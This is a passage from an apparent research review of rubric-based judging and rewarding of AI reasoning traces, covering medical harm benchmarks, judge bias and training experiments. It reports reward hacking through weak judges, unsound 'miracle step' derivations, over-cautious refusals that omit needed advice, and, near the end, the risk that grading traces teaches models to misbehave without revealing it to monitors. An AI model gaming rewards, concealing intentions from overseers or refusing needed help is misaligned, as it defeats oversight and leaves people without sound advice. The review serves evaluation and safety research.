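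A rule grades each damaged trace on a four-level scale from Minor to Critical, based on how much the error disrupts the trace and how critical the targeted step is to safety. The grades are reproducible, but disruption is a flawed measure of harm. An error that spreads through six steps may not harm the patient, while one wrong dose in the last step could be fatal. The grades also barely distinguish between traces, since 6,326 of the 6,500 (97.3%) are Major or Critical. Zheng and colleagues note that the grades describe constructed errors and are not independent ratings of clinical harm.

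The labels for error type are more useful. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on similar data, and it detected 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of steps with a missed safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Omissions were hard to detect even after training on thousands of examples. The model had no reference analysis to compare against, and having one might have helped.

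Having clinicians rate the harm costs more but gives a better measure. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 100 real cases in which a general physician wrote to a specialist for advice. Physicians also made 1,000 variants by changing details that should not affect the right course of action. Across the cases, the benchmark lists 4,249 actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Specialists rated how far the benefit of each action outweighed its harm, and how serious it would be to take a wrong action or omit a right one. They gave 12,747 ratings, an average of three per action.

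Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst system's rate was about two-thirds of that. Ending a trace with "I can't advise on this" could therefore have seriously hurt the patient in more than a third of these cases, though a judge may see it as safe because it recommends nothing dangerous.

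The 80% figure depends partly on the method. The longer the list of good actions, the more a short answer can omit. Prompts that encouraged complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse, so longer answers don't reliably solve the problem. The ratings measure harm that could follow if someone acted on the advice and nobody noticed the problem, and they apply to recommendations, not to reasoning traces.

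Even so, the finding suggests that a criterion for missing steps may improve safety more than one for dangerous statements. It also offers a sounder basis for weights than a developer's intuition. Someone writing the warfarin rubric could ask physicians how much harm omitting each key step would cause. They would presumably rate omitting the bleeding warning as far more harmful than omitting the suggestion of paracetamol, and the weights could reflect the difference.

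### Harmful content in the trace

Most safety tests look only at the final answer, but some products also display the reasoning trace, developers store it in logs, and software agents may pass it on to other programs. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, therefore audited both the trace and the answer. They gave 15 reasoning models about 41,000 prompts each, drawn from seven public collections of harmful requests, attempts to get around safety training, and real conversations.

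Two language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, scored every trace and answer on the same twenty principles, including physical harm, privacy, medical misinformation and child safety. A score of 1 means no meaningful concern and 5 means a severe violation. Li and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores for each principle and counted a trace or answer as unsafe if any average reached 4. If one judge gave a 5 and the other a 2, the average was 3.5, so the text counted as safe on that principle.

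| | Lowest rate among the models | Highest rate among the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 0.02% (GPT-OSS-20B) | 3.05% (DeepMath-Zero-7B) |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 0.03% (GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1) | 1.69% (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) |

For 41,000 prompts, the first row means about 8 cases for the best model and 1,250 for the worst. In a typical case, the model considered practical details of a violent act in its trace and then refused to help. A test that checked only the answers would have passed it. The second row covers the opposite pattern. In one case, a model reasoned harmlessly about a request presented as fiction, then gave real and dangerous instructions in its answer.

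These are shares of all prompts, including many that led to nothing unsafe, so we can't tell from them how often an unsafe trace is followed by a safe answer. The results also only partly support the idea that traces are more dangerous than answers. Average severity was higher for traces than for answers in all 15 models, but the largest gap was 0.028 points on a five-point scale. Among the severe cases, six of the 15 models, including both Claude models and Kimi-K2.5, had more unsafe answers after safe traces than safe answers after unsafe traces. Checking only the trace or only the answer would therefore miss some severe cases.

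One reason for caution about the judges is that both were also among the 15 models tested. Three people scored 80 samples on all twenty principles, and the judges agreed with them at least as well as the three people agreed with each other. That is reassuring, but agreement is easy when nearly every score is a 1. In the full audit, every model's average score was below 1.1, so if the 80 samples were similar, they contained few of the severe cases that determine the rates in the table.

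A criterion for harmful content can also conflict with the one for harm analysis. A model usually has to mention a danger to explain why a request is dangerous, so a judge that reacts to alarming words will mark down the traces with the most careful harm analysis. The harmful-content criterion should penalize a trace only if it gives someone practical help in causing harm beyond what the request already contains. "Mixing these products releases a toxic gas, so I should warn the user" would pass, but a trace with quantities and a method would fail, even if it ended in a refusal.

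### Verdicts that don't follow from their reasons

Asking a judge to explain its verdict seems like a natural safeguard, but the explanation and the verdict may not match. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied this in guardrails, which are models that read a user's request or another model's response and decide whether it is safe. Some guardrails write out their reasons first. Wang and colleagues check those reasons in two ways. One check is whether the reasons apply the written safety policy correctly to the text in question. The other is whether the verdict follows from the reasons. They combine the two scores as

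S = λG + (1 − λ)E

where G is the score for applying the policy, E is the score for whether the verdict follows, and λ sets the balance between them.

Wang and colleagues call it under-enforcement when the reasons describe a harmful request but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the reasons describe something permissible but the verdict is "unsafe". Ordinary training on written reasons left both failures. They reduced them by training only on examples with a high S and by adjusting the model's internal activity to resemble its activity on those examples. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the F1 score for detecting harmful prompts rose from 69.9 to 81.6. The best earlier guardrail that gives reasons had reached 80.8, so earlier methods could already achieve most of the improvement over the starting model.

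A judge can be more consistent without being more accurate. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, a version trained by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, had a higher average S for prompts than ConsisGuard (9.65 against 9.36) but a lower F1 (80.7 against 81.6). A judge can apply a policy plausibly, follow its own reasons faithfully and still be wrong about whether the text is harmful. The consistency scores also come from a model, and Wang and colleagues say that broader checking by people would strengthen them.

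The formula has the same problem that the safety flag was meant to fix in the mean. With λ at one half, a judge that applies the policy perfectly but then gives the opposite verdict still gets half the marks. For auditing a judge, it is better to report G and E separately and treat any low E as a failed verdict.

Both checks also apply to rubrics for reasoning traces. If a judge writes that the trace never connects the bleeding risk to the advice but marks the "consequence" criterion as met, that is under-enforcement, and a program could flag the case for human review without medical knowledge. The same test works on the trace itself. Recommending ibuprofen after identifying a bleeding risk is under-enforcement, and refusing to answer after finding no particular risk is the opposite error.

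### Judges that see danger everywhere

Some judges flag almost every step. The figures below are for the damaged traces in MedPRMBench, which contain both wrong and sound steps. The last row shows the model Zheng and colleagues trained for the task.

| Judge | Wrong steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 25.7% |
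| Meditron3-8B | 9.7% | 3.6% |
| Trained 8-billion-parameter model | 75.7% | 4.8% |

QwQ-32B caught the most errors of the five models, but it flagged sound steps almost as often as wrong ones, so its flags are almost useless for telling which steps are wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did far better but still flagged more than a quarter of the sound steps.

Ratings of harm vary in a similar way. In *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), a jury of five language models rated 2,849 answers to medical questions from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, unfair treatment, anxiety and unnecessary cost. Gemma 3's scores for social harm averaged 2.08 times the jury's mean, and Nemotron's scores for privacy harm averaged 2.33 times the mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder's scores for false information averaged 0.40 times the mean. These ratios show that the jurors disagreed,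 but not which of them was right. A developer who used a single juror would have mistaken its tendency to score high or low for a property of the answers.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa limit this by taking the median of the five scores. If the jurors give 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the mean is 0.42 but the median is 0.3, so the one very high score makes no difference. An answer counts as Critical if the median for any kind of harm reaches 0.4. Of the 2,849 answers, 235 (about 8%) were Critical. The median doesn't correct a bias that most jurors share, and one juror was the model that had written the answers.

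The cut-off is also questionable. The instructions to the jurors described scores up to 0.5 as "Acceptable", so an answer with a median of 0.45 would be Acceptable on the jurors' scale but Critical in the results. Small decisions like this can change how dangerous a model appears even when its answers stay the same. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite an earlier experiment in which different models' absolute scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of just 0.042, although each model was fairly consistent with itself. With so little agreement between models, a cut-off that suits one judge can't simply be reused for another.

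The wording of a criterion can also encourage overreaction. "The trace identifies all potential risks" sets no limit, because a writer can always add another risk. "The trace identifies the risks on the list, and presents no remote risk as likely" lets the judge stop at the end of the list and makes exaggeration a fault. Under the second wording, a trace that warned the man with the ice pack about amputation would lose marks.

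Developers should include safe cases that look alarming at first when they test such criteria, because making a judge more alert to danger can also cause more false alarms. When Zheng and colleagues kept examples of missed safety checks in the training data, the share of missed checks their model caught was 20.2 percentage points higher, but the share of sound traces with at least one false alarm was also 1.6 points higher. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many traces are flawed. If 100 of 1,000 traces have one missed check each, the change catches about 20 more missed checks and wrongly flags about 14 more sound traces. If only 10 do, it catches about 2 more and wrongly flags about 16 more.

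## Training experiments that reward a model for meeting trace criteria

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in testing, where they only make the score wrong. During training, the developer adjusts the model to raise the score, so the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Most training experiments with rubrics report gains, but it is often hard to tell how much comes from better reasoning.

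### From verdicts to a reward

The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. Most use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

1. The model writes several traces for the same problem.
2. A judge checks each trace against the criteria, and a program combines the verdicts into one reward, usually the weighted share of criteria met.
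3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training makes the words of above-average traces more likely and those of below-average traces less likely.

The comparison in the third step gives each trace an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here, r is the trace's reward, m is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. This advantage belongs to a whole trace, unlike the step advantage that Du and colleagues measured. With the three weighted criteria from the first warfarin example, a group of four traces might look like this:

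| Trace | Bleeding risk (5) | Paracetamol (2) | Ask a pharmacist or doctor (1) | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.000 | +1.37 |
| B | Yes | No | No | 0.625 | +0.34 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 0.375 | −0.34 |
| D | No | No | No | 0.000 | −1.37 |

Because the comparison is relative, training can reinforce a trace in one group and discourage the same trace in another. If trace C appeared with three traces that met no criteria, its advantage would be +1.73. Training would reinforce trace C, which never mentions bleeding, more strongly than it reinforces the perfect trace in the table. A criterion can't favour one trace over another if every trace in the group meets it or none does, however important it is.

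### Writing the criteria from a reference answer

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to medicine and science. They gave a strong language model each question with a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A response met a pitfall criterion if it avoided the mistake. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each question. GPT-4o-mini judged the whole responses, which had no separate trace.

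Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others to find out how much the reference answers helped. In every version below, the judge gave each response one overall rating.

| What the judge had besides the question and response | HealthBench score after training |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
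| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about 8 points. Using the reference to write the rubric added about 4 more, making the result about as good as with physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the plain reference answer, but the margin in this table is only 0.3 points.

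HealthBench grades with rubrics, so it closely resembles the training of models that used rubrics for similar conversations. Rubric training also helped on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where accuracy was up to 7% higher in relative terms than after training with a judge that had no rubric. A fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the trained models in the main comparison. If it wrongly rewarded something in training, it could make the same mistake in the comparison.

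### Miracle steps in mathematics

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a reason to use a rubric in mathematics even though a program can check the final answer. The researchers began with Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained only on whether its final answers were right. Four annotators read 680 of its solutions and classified 131 cases of unsound reasoning that ended in a right answer.

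In 21 of these cases, the model made a miracle step, meaning it stated the correct result without a valid derivation. For example, in a problem that required finding two functions, the model made two failed attempts, then simply wrote the correct answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, and checked it only for n = 1. The most common fault, found in 34 cases, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0.

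The researchers suspected that the model remembered some of the answers. To test this, they had it answer without showing any reasoning and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. This fits the memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because 64 guesses could include the correct answer even if the model didn't remember it.

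The Rubric Reward Model is a grader trained to discourage solutions that reach the right answer by unsound reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with instructions to require a logical link between steps but accept any valid method. Gemini also scored sample solutions from 0 to 10, and the grader learned to reproduce those scores. The grader's scores were informative but far from perfect. Of the solutions it scored 0, 98.2% reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, as did 17.6% of those it scored 10.

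The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B again with the grader's score as the reward, and compared the resulting model with the one trained on answers. The table shows the share of problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics competition that each model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

| What counted as solved | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
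| Right answer with sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

The improvement is large, but one sound solution in 1,024 attempts is enough to count, so the table is weak evidence of how good a typical solution is. The counts of particular faults are better evidence. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions having more opportunities for error.

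Gemini wrote the rubrics and decided which solutions were sound in the final test, so it could have been biased towards the model trained on its own rubrics. The researchers had people check about 860 of its decisions and found that Gemini wrongly rejected 17% of the sound solutions from the rubric-trained model and 16% of those from the other model, which is good evidence against such bias. The grader stayed fixed while the model changed, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it might undervalue new but valid reasoning later in training.

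### Giving credit to the right step

The Rubric Reward Model gives one score to a whole solution, so training penalizes sound steps in a bad solution along with the mistakes. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step in 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B. It judged 18.2% of the steps wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9% of the steps right in solutions with an incorrect answer.

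These shares depend on the judge's accuracy. In 18 solutions, the judge approved every step but the final answer was wrong. It probably missed an error in some of these, though some answers may have been cut off or misread. In the tests with planted flaws, judges that saw one step at a time wrongly flagged at least 10% of sound steps, so false alarms could account for a good part of the 18.2%. Judge errors matter less for the 49.9%, because even a fairly high error rate would leave many sound steps in failed solutions.

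Xie and colleagues' method has the model number its steps. For each criterion, the judge decides whether it applies and names the step that it concerns. Recommended moves share 0.8 points, optional extras share 1 point, and known mistakes share a penalty of 1 point. Suppose a rubric lists four recommended moves and two known mistakes. If the second step of a solution makes one of the moves and one of the mistakes, its score is

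0.8/4 − 1/2 = −0.3

The program compares this score with the scores for the second steps of other solutions to the same problem, and applies the result only to the words in that step. It then adds a separate advantage to the whole solution, based on whether the final answer is correct.

Comparing steps by number is imprecise, because one solution may do in its second step what another does in its third. Omissions are also hard to handle. A missing key step has no words to adjust, so whichever existing step the judge connects with the criterion loses credit instead.

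Step-by-step rewards still led to higher accuracy than the alternatives. Average accuracy across six mathematics tests was 67.3% after training on answers with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, 69.0% with the method of Gunjal and colleagues, and 72.5% with step-by-step rewards. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 72.3%, 73.1% and 75.8%.

Xie and colleagues argue that scoring whole responses with rubrics also encourages pointless self-checking, because judges reward visible effort. On the AIME 2025 competition, 48.1% of responses from the model trained with the older rubric method looped, compared with 26.5% under their method. A response counted as looping if, for example, it had more than 20 self-correction phrases or restarted from step 1.

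However, the model already looped in 56.8% of its responses before this training, so the older method did not create the problem. The kind of looping changed. Self-correcting phrases rose from an average of 0.9 per response before training to 25.4 with the older method and 14.8 with the new one. This supports the suspicion about visible effort, but Xie and colleagues' comparison has no figures for a model trained only on answers, which might also have learned to check itself more.

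The reported Faithful Reasoning Rate also rose, from 34.5% to 46.7%. This is the share of solutions with a right answer and no wrong steps, so despite its name it measures validity. Both figures come from small samples, with 10 of 29 solutions meeting the standard before and 14 of 30 after.

Better evidence for step-by-step rewards comes from medicine. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to answer medical questions with a search tool. Their yes-or-no criteria cover five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding relevant evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision. The judge applies only the criteria that suit each step. For example, it checks whether the model is looking for relevant evidence when the model searches, but checks the review of the decision only when the model answers.

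| Reward used in training | Average accuracy, 1.7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy, 4-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Right answer | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Right answer, plus criteria scored over the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Right answer, plus criteria scored step by step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

Criteria that applied to the whole attempt added half a point or less, but criteria that applied to single steps added 6.8 and 4.7 points over training on answers alone. On one of the seven tests, however, the larger model scored lower with step-by-step criteria (63.5%) than after training on answers (66.1%). Reviewing the decision remained rare after training, though the larger model's score for it rose from 9.0% to 19.1%.

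Zhang and colleagues started with 26 criteria and used 300 sample traces to reduce them to 15. They merged criteria with closely correlated verdicts, rewrote those that rarely applied, and removed any that more than 95% or fewer than 5% of the traces met. A medical expert then edited the list. Removing criteria that almost every trace meets makes sense in training, because they rarely distinguish one trace from another. But this could remove a rule against dangerous advice, and nothing in the reward would then discourage the model from breaking that rule later, so safety criteria should be exempt from such pruning.

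### Rewards for coverage and for avoiding past errors

In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether scientific drawings, such as circuits and function plots, are correct and to suggest corrections. The model's mistakes came mainly from overlooking evidence, so the researchers gave each trace a reward equal to the share of checkpoints it addressed correctly, such as whether a curve passes through the origin. They combined this with a reward for the right verdict, and gave the verdict more weight as the model's accuracy improved.

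Before reinforcement learning, the model judged 80.1% of drawings correctly. The combined reward raised this to 83.6%, while a different reward, for the verdict, the explanation and the suggested correction, raised it to 82.7%. Using the two rewards one after the other gave 86.3%. Coverage plausibly helped, but the figures don't isolate its effect, because the combined reward also depended on the verdict and Chen, Lin and colleagues don't compare it with a reward for the verdict alone.

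Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, listed errors a trace should avoid rather than content it should include. For their mathematics experiment, they collected 200 traces in which a small model had reached a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the traces with the correct answers and described each error and how to recognise it. During training, a cheaper judge picked out the errors relevant to a new trace's topic, then checked the trace for them. A trace earned the reward only if the judge found none.

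The trained model answered 15.2% of 340 mathematics problems correctly. Training with the same judge but no list gave 10.5%, and training with a program that checked the answers gave 16.1%. The model trained with the list beat the one trained without it by 4.7 percentage points, or about 16 problems, which Weir and colleagues describe in relative terms as a 45% improvement. All three scores are the best results from repeated checks during training, so they are probably somewhat too high.

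This method performs nearly as well as answer checking with less than a fifth as many correct answers, not counting the 1,600 worked solutions that every version of the model had trained on beforehand.

Weir and colleagues got their best results when they penalised very short traces. This makes sense because a shorter trace has fewer chances to match a listed error. A rubric encourages a model to write too little if it lists only errors, and too much if it lists only key steps.

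### Reward hacking by way of the judge or the rubric

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied two ways a model can raise its score without giving better responses. The model can exploit a judge that credits criteria the response doesn't meet, or a rubric that leaves out something important. The second can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes.

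To measure judge error, they trained the same model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training iterations, three leading models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it, so the rates below, which take the criteria's weights into account, are cautious estimates.

| Judge used in training | Wrong among new credits, medicine | Wrong among new credits, science |
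| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the majority of the three models on 82.9% of the criteria when judging ordinary responses to medical questions, but late in training, almost two-thirds of its new credits were wrong. Good agreement on ordinary responses therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. This also casts some doubt on the gains in *Rubrics as Rewards*, where GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards.

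Results on HealthBench are consistent with this. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

When the judges gave credit wrongly, they made three kinds of mistake about equally often. In 36% of cases, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when it was missing or only implied. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The stronger judge made about one-seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Careful wording of the criteria could prevent some of these mistakes, for example by limiting each criterion to one conclusion and ruling out vague substitutes such as "the drugs interact".

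Using the stronger judge did not compensate for gaps in the rubric. The three leading models compared responses from the model trained with this judge in medicine with those from the original model. They preferred the trained model for 85.8% of the prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original for 78.4% when they did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

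The likely reason for the decline is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain and less than 9% to errors or unwanted content it should avoid. With training, the share of criteria met rose by 14.9 percentage points for content to include and fell by 2.0 points for content to avoid. Responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a rubric with more weight on errors would prevent the decline.

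Training with the stronger judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric. Language models made all these comparisons, and they may share a bias against long responses. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each version of the training only once.

The researchers found a useful warning sign that needs no outside judge. They collected the model's responses with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely the model was to write those same responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In training with the weak judge, they stopped converging about midway, within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores, while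 the weak judge's own scores kept rising. A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubric has the right criteria.

### Whether developers should grade traces in training

Even with a perfect judge and a complete rubric, rewarding a model for meeting trace criteria could make its traces less useful for detecting misbehaviour. Developers read traces to find out whether a model is misbehaving, for example by planning to cheat on a test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs, but researchers at the company and elsewhere worry that changes in training could undermine it. If a grader penalises traces that mention cheating, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and a grader that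 relies on the trace can't tell which it did.

OpenAI tries to avoid penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to an announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, but it discovered a limited amount of accidental trace grading that had affected released models. It fixed the rewards involved and found no clear evidence that the traces had become less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. These findings are only mildly reassuring about trace rubrics, because deliberate use of one would put much more pressure on the traces than a limited accident did.

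The training experiments can't settle whether the text still reflects how the model reached its answer, because they only measure whether answers are right and whether a judge approves of the reasoning. For example, the number of miracle steps fell, but a model that remembers an answer can satisfy the rubric and lower that number either by working the problem out or by inventing a plausible derivation that leads to the answer it remembers. The rubric-trained model also solved more problems, which invented derivations wouldn't explain, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

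*FaithMed* shows how closely a model can adapt its traces to the criteria. Zhang and colleagues left each of the five parts out of the reward in turn, and the score for the omitted part was more than 8 points lower in four cases and about 3 points lower in the fifth. This is encouraging for developers who want better medical reasoning, but worrying for those who want to use the traces to catch misconduct, because a model might learn to hide its intentions just as readily.

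One argument for grading traces anyway is that not grading them doesn't make them reliable. The model that made 175 miracle steps had trained only on final answers. Another argument is that when no program can check the answer, a developer has to reward something a judge can read.

The risk of rewarding a model for meeting trace criteria probably depends on the criteria. Rewarding it for stating that ibuprofen and warfarin can cause bleeding doesn't obviously encourage it to conceal anything, although it may learn to include the sentence without using it. A reward for showing no intention to deceive directly encourages the model to keep such intentions out of the text. The risk from rewarding harm analysis is in between, since a model could learn to recite who might be hurt after it has already chosen its advice.

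A developer could instead have the model explain its reasoning in the response, reward that explanation, and use the trace rubric only for testing. Training would then not reward the trace directly, but the developer would have less control over it, and rewarding the explanation might still change the trace indirectly. To check for that, the developer could plant hints in prompts, as Young did, and compare how often the traces mention them before and after training.

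## Binary verdicts, graded scores and natural-language feedback compared

A judge can report its findings on a trace as yes-or-no verdicts, a grade or a written comment. The table gives the judgement of the warfarin trace in all three forms. The grade and the comment are invented but fit the faults already described.

| Form | Judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Four binary verdicts | Has all five key steps: no. Free of speculation: no. Free of contradiction: no. Adequate harm analysis: no. |
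| One graded score | 2 out of 5 |
| Written comment | The trace warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, but it also claims that a couple of tablets would make no difference. Withdraw that claim. His message gives no cause for the pain, so call arthritis a possibility or leave it out. Suggest paracetamol. |

The verdicts keep the four kinds of fault apart, and a program can count them across thousands of traces, but they don't show how large each fault is. The trace has three of the five key steps, but it would get the same first verdict if it had none, and adding the suggestion of paracetamol wouldn't change that verdict. The trace's total is 0 out of 4, while a blank page would get 2 because it contains no speculation and no contradiction. Some of this happens because one criterion bundles five requirements. With a separate verdict for each key step, the trace would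 get credit for the three it has.

The grade gives a rough idea of overall quality and can rise as the trace improves, but a developer can't tell from a 2 what went wrong. From the comment, the developer can learn where the trace went wrong, why, and how to fix it. But the comment doesn't follow a fixed list of points. This one doesn't mention the missing step about the stomach lining, and a reader can't tell whether the judge overlooked the omission or thought it too minor to raise. Shan and Shao describe a similar trade-off, calling binary checklists easy to combine but coarse, and free-text critiques expressive but hard to turn into a number. They place scales that describe each level between the two.

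### What a sum of verdicts hides

If the four criteria have equal weight, six different patterns of verdicts give a score of 0.5. A trace with every key step and a good harm analysis, but also an invented symptom and a contradiction, gets the same score as the blank page. In general, k equally weighted criteria allow 2ᵏ patterns but only k + 1 totals, so ten criteria allow 1,024 patterns but only 11 totals.

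Unequal weights can remove ties. With the weights of 5, 2 and 1 in the first warfarin example, all eight patterns have different totals. Adding up the judge's graded scores instead of its verdicts can also remove ties, but it can change how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that the gap between a satisfied and an unsatisfied criterion can be wider for some criteria than for others. If a judge's scores run from 0.1 to 0.9 for contradiction but only from 0.4 to 0.6 for speculation, contradiction counts four times as much relative to speculation as the official weights specify.

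Binary verdicts can also hide a change in the model. If training makes harm analyses worse and their scores fall from 0.9 to 0.6, they all still pass when the pass mark is 0.5. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (2026) describes such changes, including some caused by reward hacking. It also constructs a change that doesn't show up in continuous scores, so a finer scale gives only partial protection.

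Even more information is lost when a judge only picks the better of two traces. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the preference between two responses can be worked out from their verdicts, but not the reverse. It therefore makes sense to store the verdicts even when training uses only a total.

One fix is to let some criteria cancel credit instead of adding every criterion to the score. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, does this with pitfalls: a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the answer and for the other criteria. If the false reassurance about ibuprofen were such a pitfall, no number of good points could make up for it. But a single false alarm would also cancel the whole reward, so this only makes sense for faults the judge identifies reliably.

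### Using the whole pattern

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, propose a different repair. Their Rubric Response Theory, from September 2026, borrows from educational testing the idea that a student's pattern of right and wrong answers contains more information than the total. The chance that a response meets a criterion is

P(yes) = Φ(a(z − b))

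Here, z is the quality of the response. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a determines how sharply that chance rises around b. Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. A network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, then adjusts its predictions as new verdicts arrive. A program computes the reward, which is the z that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a starting assumption that most responses are near average.

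A simplified version, with a slightly different curve, shows how this breaks ties. Responses then rank by the sum of the discriminations of the criteria they pass. Suppose the discriminations are 2.0 for key steps, 1.5 for harm analysis, 1.0 for contradiction and 0.6 for speculation:

| Criteria passed | Ordinary score | Sum of discriminations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key steps, harm analysis | 0.5 | 3.5 |
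| Key steps, contradiction | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Key steps, speculation | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Harm analysis, contradiction | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Harm analysis, speculation | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Contradiction, speculation | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The blank page now ranks last. In the full version, difficulty also affects the scores, sometimes in ways a developer might struggle to explain to the doctor who wrote the rubric. Suppose there are three easy criteria (b = −1) and one hard one (b = 1), all with a discrimination of 1, and quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A trace that passes only two easy criteria gets about −0.42, while one that passes only the hard criterion and one easy one gets −0.33. With three hard criteria and one easy one, passing the easy criterion is worth more. A trace that passes only the easy criterion and one hard one gets 0.42, while one that passes only two hard ones gets 0.33, because failing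 an easy criterion is strong evidence of a poor response.

Yazdani and colleagues compared this reward with the usual weighted sum when training Qwen3.5-4B. The share of criteria met, averaged over four datasets, was 1.7 percentage points higher with this reward. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The method can also pick the most informative criteria to judge. With half as many judgments, it came within 0.1 points of the weighted sum using all of them. The team trained each version only once.

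Another of their tests suggests the extra information in the pattern is modest. They hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the rest. For a given criterion, the full model predicted which responses would pass no better than a plain average of the other verdicts. Both scored 65.8% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. The model's advantage came from accounting for which criteria were hard.

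The method also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so that a better response is more likely to pass every one of them. Criteria for traces may not fit this assumption, because a model that writes more will probably cover more key steps but also make more unsupported claims, which is roughly what Mahmoud and colleagues saw in training. A criterion's discrimination measures how much it reveals about quality, not how important it is, so a rule against a rare but deadly piece of advice could end up counting for little.

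### Criteria that every trace passes or fails

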